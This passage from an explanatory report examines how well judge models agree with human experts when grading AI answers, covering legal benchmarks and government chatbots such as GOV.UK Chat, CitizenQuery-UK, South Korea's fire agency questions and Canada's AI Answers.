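The published figures allow a rough correction. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 75% of decisions and split two to one on the rest. GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single attorney depends on how often it matched the majority on those split decisions. If it matched on three quarters of them, its average agreement was about 83%, the same as between attorneys. The figure could be anywhere from 79% to 87%, so GPT-5.4 may agree with an attorney slightly more or slightly less often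 than another attorney would.

This assumes that the 83.4% is the agreement between pairs of attorneys, as in the paper's table. In the main text, it is each attorney's agreement with the majority. If the main text is right, the judges' lead would be more impressive, because each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority it was compared with.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the judge as a replacement for a human grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one grader at a time and checks whether the judge or that grader agrees more with the rest. Nagl reports that the judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed this test against three experts. But the test requires the same people to grade every answer, and busy lawyers often grade only a few each.

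*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws several human verdicts on each answer, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, with three graders, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. If the human panel has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04. The test repeats this on many random samples, and the judge has to stay within the limit in about 95% of them.

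Across 20 data sets, judges passed the test in 95 of 201 combinations of judge and data set, even with the best prompt for each. About 100 graded items were often enough for the test, so Drozdov and colleagues could probably run it on the decisions they already have.

### Rubrics taken from court judgments

Agreement between lawyers is highest for rubrics based on an official source. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used about 24,000 Korean court judgments in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, a family sued an insurer after a death. The main issue was whether the insurer had to pay, which depended on whether the death resulted from a sudden, unforeseen and external accident. Each of those conditions became a separate issue in the tree.

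A model has to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. It earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for covering the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. If there are four issues under the main one, an answer that gets the order right, covers three issues and agrees with the court on two of them earns 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8 points.

Seven lawyers in two separate groups graded answers to 44 cases, and the two groups' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges had alphas between 0.62 and 0.74 with the lawyers. The small open model Gemma 3 12B had 0.53, and Gemma 3 4B only 0.20. Even with the court's conclusions in the rubric, a judge model has to recognize when two differently worded arguments are legally the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose errors the researchers examined most closely, was too lenient because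 it accepted concepts similar to the court's but legally different.

The lawyers agreed partly because Lee and colleagues left out cases in which judges have discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. The court's order also accounts for half the points and is relatively easy to check, so two graders can give similar totals while disagreeing about some of the reasoning. A rubric taken from one judgment could be too strict for an exam question with several defensible answers.

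The judges also agreed more with one another when they used these rubrics than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10, even though they had the full judgment when giving the single score. The lawyers didn't use the 0-to-10 scale, so it isn't clear whether the rubrics also brought the judges closer to the lawyers.

### Matching the method to the decision

Pairwise comparison is a good way to rank AI systems. It takes lawyers less than half as long as grading by checklist, and pooling many judgments makes up for each one being unreliable. Researchers should compare answers of similar length, or at least check whether the ranking changes when they do. A rubric can still help with ranking when systems differ in which issues they cover. Nagl describes a study of four US law school exams in which a judge that compared papers using the professor's rubric did no better than one that scored each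 paper with it.

A grader who has to give reasons needs a rubric, because it records which requirement the student missed, and an examiner can check that verdict. A student who learns only that another paper was better can't tell what to improve or what to contest in an appeal. Nagl adds that a paper's rank depends on which other papers are graded with it, so the same paper could pass one year and fail the next.

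Comparing two answers also cannot show whether either is safe to use, because the better one may still be wrong. An average rubric score can mislead too. In Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points, but only 42.9% of its answers met every criterion and cited valid sources. Drozdov and colleagues use the stricter figure as their main result because one missed exception can reverse a legal conclusion. Their source check found that 4.3% of all answers met every criterion but had a bad citation.

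Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the benchmark's judge partly because it wrongly passes about as many criteria as it wrongly fails, which keeps the models' scores close to what attorneys would give. But GPT-5.4 passed about one in six of the criteria that the attorneys had failed, while Gemini passed about one in eleven. A law firm screening answers before clients see them should probably prefer Gemini, even though its lawyers would have to review more correct answers.

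Either judge would need a list of everything a correct answer must contain. Legal Research Bench can supply one because it includes only questions with objective answers. If a client asks whether to accept a settlement, experienced lawyers may disagree about what the advice has to include, so a lawyer would still have to read the answer.

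## Government answers checked against official guidance

A judge model grading answers about government services can usually compare them with official text, because governments publish the rules those answers have to follow. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), answers questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other services using only guidance published on the government's website. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), it launched in the GOV.UK app on May 14, 2026. More than 7,800 people had already asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after an unannounced release in March.

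### How GDS grades its chatbot

GOV.UK Chat searches the guidance for sections close in meaning to the question, and a Claude model writes an answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for evaluating it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the guidance the search found |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
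| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content |

Judge models test each change to the system, partly against questions with known good answers. Subject experts and content designers from GDS and other departments review conversation logs, and security specialists try to make the chatbot misbehave. Once a version is in use, automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review.

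### What 90% accuracy means

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that answers fell short of the standard of accuracy GOV.UK requires, and that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Later that year, in *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS described working with experts at HMRC, the UK tax authority, to score answers.

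The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics by March 2026. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Answers often fail because they cover only part of the question, so the other 10% are not all false, and GDS doesn't report how many are. An incomplete answer can also do harm, for example if it names the right form but leaves out the deadline.

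The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately.

Both experts and automated tools produce the accuracy scores. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. With a sample that size, the 90% figure would have a margin of error of less than two points, so grading mistakes are a bigger concern than chance.

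GDS has not published how often its judge models agree with its experts, which is needed to assess those mistakes. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 government transparency record for the pilot version, lists the judges' measures as factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness. It also mentions separate manual grading, but gives no results from the judges or the manual grading. The test questions and their "ideal answers" are not public. The documentation for the evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, gives Amazon's Nova models as an example of the judges. Using another company's model is sensible because Claude writes the answers, but neither the documentation nor GDS's 2026 posts about the chatbot include agreement figures.

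Without such a figure, the 90% is hard to interpret. If the graders passed 98% of accurate answers and half of inaccurate ones, a score of 90% would mean that only about 83% of answers were accurate. Expert grading should make such leniency less likely, but GDS doesn't say what share of the answers experts graded. Changes in the graders or the questions could also explain part of the rise from 76%.

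### Turning government pages into a test

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, has published a test that anyone can run. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen 2.5 72B to write questions and expected answers from the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Qwen wrote several question-answer pairs per page for people of different ages, incomes, education levels and regions, imitating the style of online forum posts. The resulting data set, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 pairs.

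The researchers tested 11 models without giving them the pages. A small classifier first removes responses that decline to answer. Llama-3.1-8B then splits each remaining answer into separate claims, as it has already done with the expected answer. Finally, the same model acts as the judge and decides whether the expected answer supports each claim. If an answer makes n claims, the judge marks S of them as supported, and the expected answer contains K facts, the score is

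Precision = S / n

Recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Majithia and colleagues chose not to have the judge read the GOV.UK page because a page often contains rules for different groups, such as people under 18 or people who are not British citizens. The judge would have to work out which rules apply to the person asking. Comparing claims with a short expected answer is easier, so a small model can do it. But Qwen must then work out which rules apply, and if it misses a condition, the judge will pass answers that miss it too.

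The published scores suggest that the judge is lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained, on average, 16.6 more claims than the expected answers had facts, yet its median score was 0.92. If an expected answer had 10 facts, the model made 27 claims, and each fact supported only one claim, the score could not exceed 0.54. To give 0.92, the judge would have to mark about 23 of the 27 claims as supported. One fact can support several narrow claims, but people who checked how the answers were split into claims found that the claims rarely overlapped, so the judge was probably accepting many claims that the expected answer didn't contain.

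People checked the benchmark only lightly. Three annotators reviewed the same 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, and the researchers used the feedback to improve the instructions for writing the pairs. People also examined 100 outputs from various stages of the judging pipeline. Majithia and colleagues report "strong alignment" between human and automated verdicts, but they give no kappa and don't separate lenient errors from strict ones. They also used this check to revise the prompts, so it wasn't an independent test of the final version.

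Another reason for caution is that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had the third-highest average score of the 11 models. It scored above the much stronger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, although GPT-5.2 answered only a sample of 500 questions. Majithia and colleagues warn that self-preference may have raised Llama's score.

### Grading against the fire agency's own replies

Officials can also write the reference answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency through a government portal, along with the agency's replies. GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official reply. Two of the researchers then graded answers that GPT-4o had written. The table shows the share of answers in each category.

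| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. It failed 15% of the answers that the researchers accepted and passed 3% of those they rejected. Wrongly failed answers outnumbered wrongly passed ones 12 to 1, even though GPT-4o was grading its own answers. A judge with these error rates would give a perfect chatbot a score of about 85%, so its scores could not be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%.

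The two researchers who rated the answers were not legal specialists. Chae and colleagues argue that specialist knowledge was unnecessary because the raters had the official reply and the relevant laws, and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). This argument is reasonable for judging whether an answer matches the reply, but less convincing for judging whether an answer that differs from the reply is also right.

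One person asked whether any parts of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that an exemption for places with outside airflow might apply, and told the person to consult the local fire station about the details. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including bathrooms and places with corrosive gas. The judge failed it, but the researchers accepted it as correct and useful. A fire officer might have agreed with the judge, because a builder could read the list and leave out detectors without asking the station. Some of the 10.8% may therefore be errors by the human raters.

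The example of a lenient error is also debatable. The agency told someone asking about a building on a military base to contact the Ministry of National Defense. The model suggested asking the fire authorities, and the judge approved its answer. Chae and colleagues count that approval as a mistake in one passage but defend the model's advice as sound in another.

### Answers graded by departmental experts

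The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) describes a trial of a chatbot that, like GOV.UK Chat, uses only government websites. About 42% of the questions concerned immigration, 25% the department that handles employment insurance and pensions, and 22% the tax agency. Experts from the responsible departments graded the answers to 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French.

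The project has since grown to four trials and more than 8,000 questions, according to FWD50's conference page *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026). The page reports that experts from 15 departments graded at least 30% of the answers and found 96.7% accuracy. The Government of Canada expects to launch the service in the 2026–27 fiscal year.

AI Answers also has automated scoring that reuses the experts' grades. According to Fast, an architect of the system, experts score an answer sentence by sentence, and software applies those scores to similar later answers. The software finds these answers by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. Reusing grades saves scarce expert time, but nearly identical sentences can differ in a date or age limit that makes one right and the other wrong. A grade can also become wrong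 when the rule changes. The published accounts of the trials don't report how often the automated scores match new grades from experts.

These evaluations come closest to having caseworkers grade answers about benefits, taxes or immigration, though the experts may not decide individual cases themselves. Neither the British nor the Canadian team has published a comparison of expert and judge-model grades for the same answers.

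Expert checks can also become rare once a tool is in routine use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* examines two AI tools the UK Home Office uses in asylum cases, one to summarize cases and one to search policy. The campaign group found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. Error rates in spot checks were higher than in the pilot, and nobody checked the quality of the text from the policy search tool.

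### Curated guidance or the open web

A public chatbot that uses only approved pages will leave some questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but independent Icelandic service that explains the European Union. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks, Gemini models answered 287 generated questions twice, once using about 670 vetted articles from the service's archive and once searching the web.

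Five social science students with a background in European affairs graded the answers and flagged unsuitable sources. The grading did not involve a judge model.

| | Vetted articles | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

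Reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the last row isn't a fair comparison. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Most of the flagged pages that reviewers commented on were about the right subject but came from partisan outlets, opinion columns or other weak sources.

The archive dates from 2011 to 2013, which explains many of its gaps. When the archive lacked the relevant material, the model's response usually stated this. The published rates imply that reviewers considered about a fifth of the archive version's non-answers publishable, whereas a judge that scores only completeness would fail all of them.

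Web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying within scope or avoiding invented facts. A judge that looks only at the text would therefore miss much of the problem with sources. Telling the model which sites to trust raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having another model check each cited page against explicit criteria, with the students' flags as test data. Those flags would be a weak standard, because two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. Reviewers also agreed little on whether an answer was publishable (0.29 on a kappa-like measure).

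The vetted approach is better for questions about tax or benefits, because the government sets the rules and other websites can only repeat them. This reasoning doesn't apply to political debates, where no official text covers all sides. GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate suggests that a large, current collection of guidance leaves far fewer gaps than a small, old one.

### When a faithful answer is wrong for the person asking

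An answer can match an official page and still mislead the person who asked, most simply when the text is outdated. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) reports an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online, but the fee for incorporating a company has been £124 or £100 since February 1, 2026.

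GOV.UK Chat can avoid this kind of error because its search index updates whenever someone changes a page, but the expected answers used to test it may go out of date. If GDS had written an ideal answer in January with the old fee, a judge using it in March would fail an answer that correctly gave the new fee. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to update the expected answers regularly. The UK Health Security Agency can similarly regenerate its benchmark when public health guidance changes.

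A page can also be out of date. Departments in the Canadian trials found outdated instructions and missing content on their own websites while grading answers. A judge that treats the page as correct could not have found the outdated instructions. This is a strong reason to keep experts involved, even if a judge checks answers against the text perfectly.

Where guidance doesn't fully cover a question, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page. This is better than guessing, but assessors may mark the answer inaccurate because it is incomplete. GDS doesn't explain how assessors treat partial answers when the missing information isn't on GOV.UK. Counting these cases separately would show whether the chatbot or the guidance needs work.

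Two official rules can also lead to different answers. One Korean question asked whether a battery storage system could share its water inlet with the sprinklers. GPT-4o relied on the sprinkler standard and answered yes, but a separate standard for storage systems requires them to have their own inlet. The judge caught the error because it had the agency's reply. A judge given only the sprinkler standard might well have accepted the answer, just as LeMAJ would accept a lease term that local law overrides.

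Personal circumstances are the hardest to check. The company fee above, for instance, matters only if the charity will be a company, and many charities are not. Or suppose a benefit is closed to couples with more than £16,000 in combined savings. Someone with £10,000 asks whether they qualify, and the chatbot says they are under the limit. If their partner has another £8,000, the answer is wrong, although the limit it gives is correct. A good answer would mention the partner's savings or ask about them.

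GOV.UK Chat can now ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, but it can't see their records and is designed not to give personal advice. Before the wider launch, the minister then responsible called it "much more accurate than the human context", according to Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation*. The consultancy objects that a human adviser can ask for more information, notice an exception or refer the person to a specialist. GDS's posts on the pilots don't support the minister's comparison because they give no accuracy figure for human advisers.

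Caseworkers could test how often an answer that follows official guidance is still wrong for the person asking. They would need a set of invented people whose circumstances are fully described, each asking a question that leaves out one important fact. The caseworkers would grade whether the chatbot's answer was right for that person or asked for the missing fact, while a judge model graded the same answers against the guidance. The share of answers that the judge passed and the caseworkers failed would show how often following the official text isn't enough.
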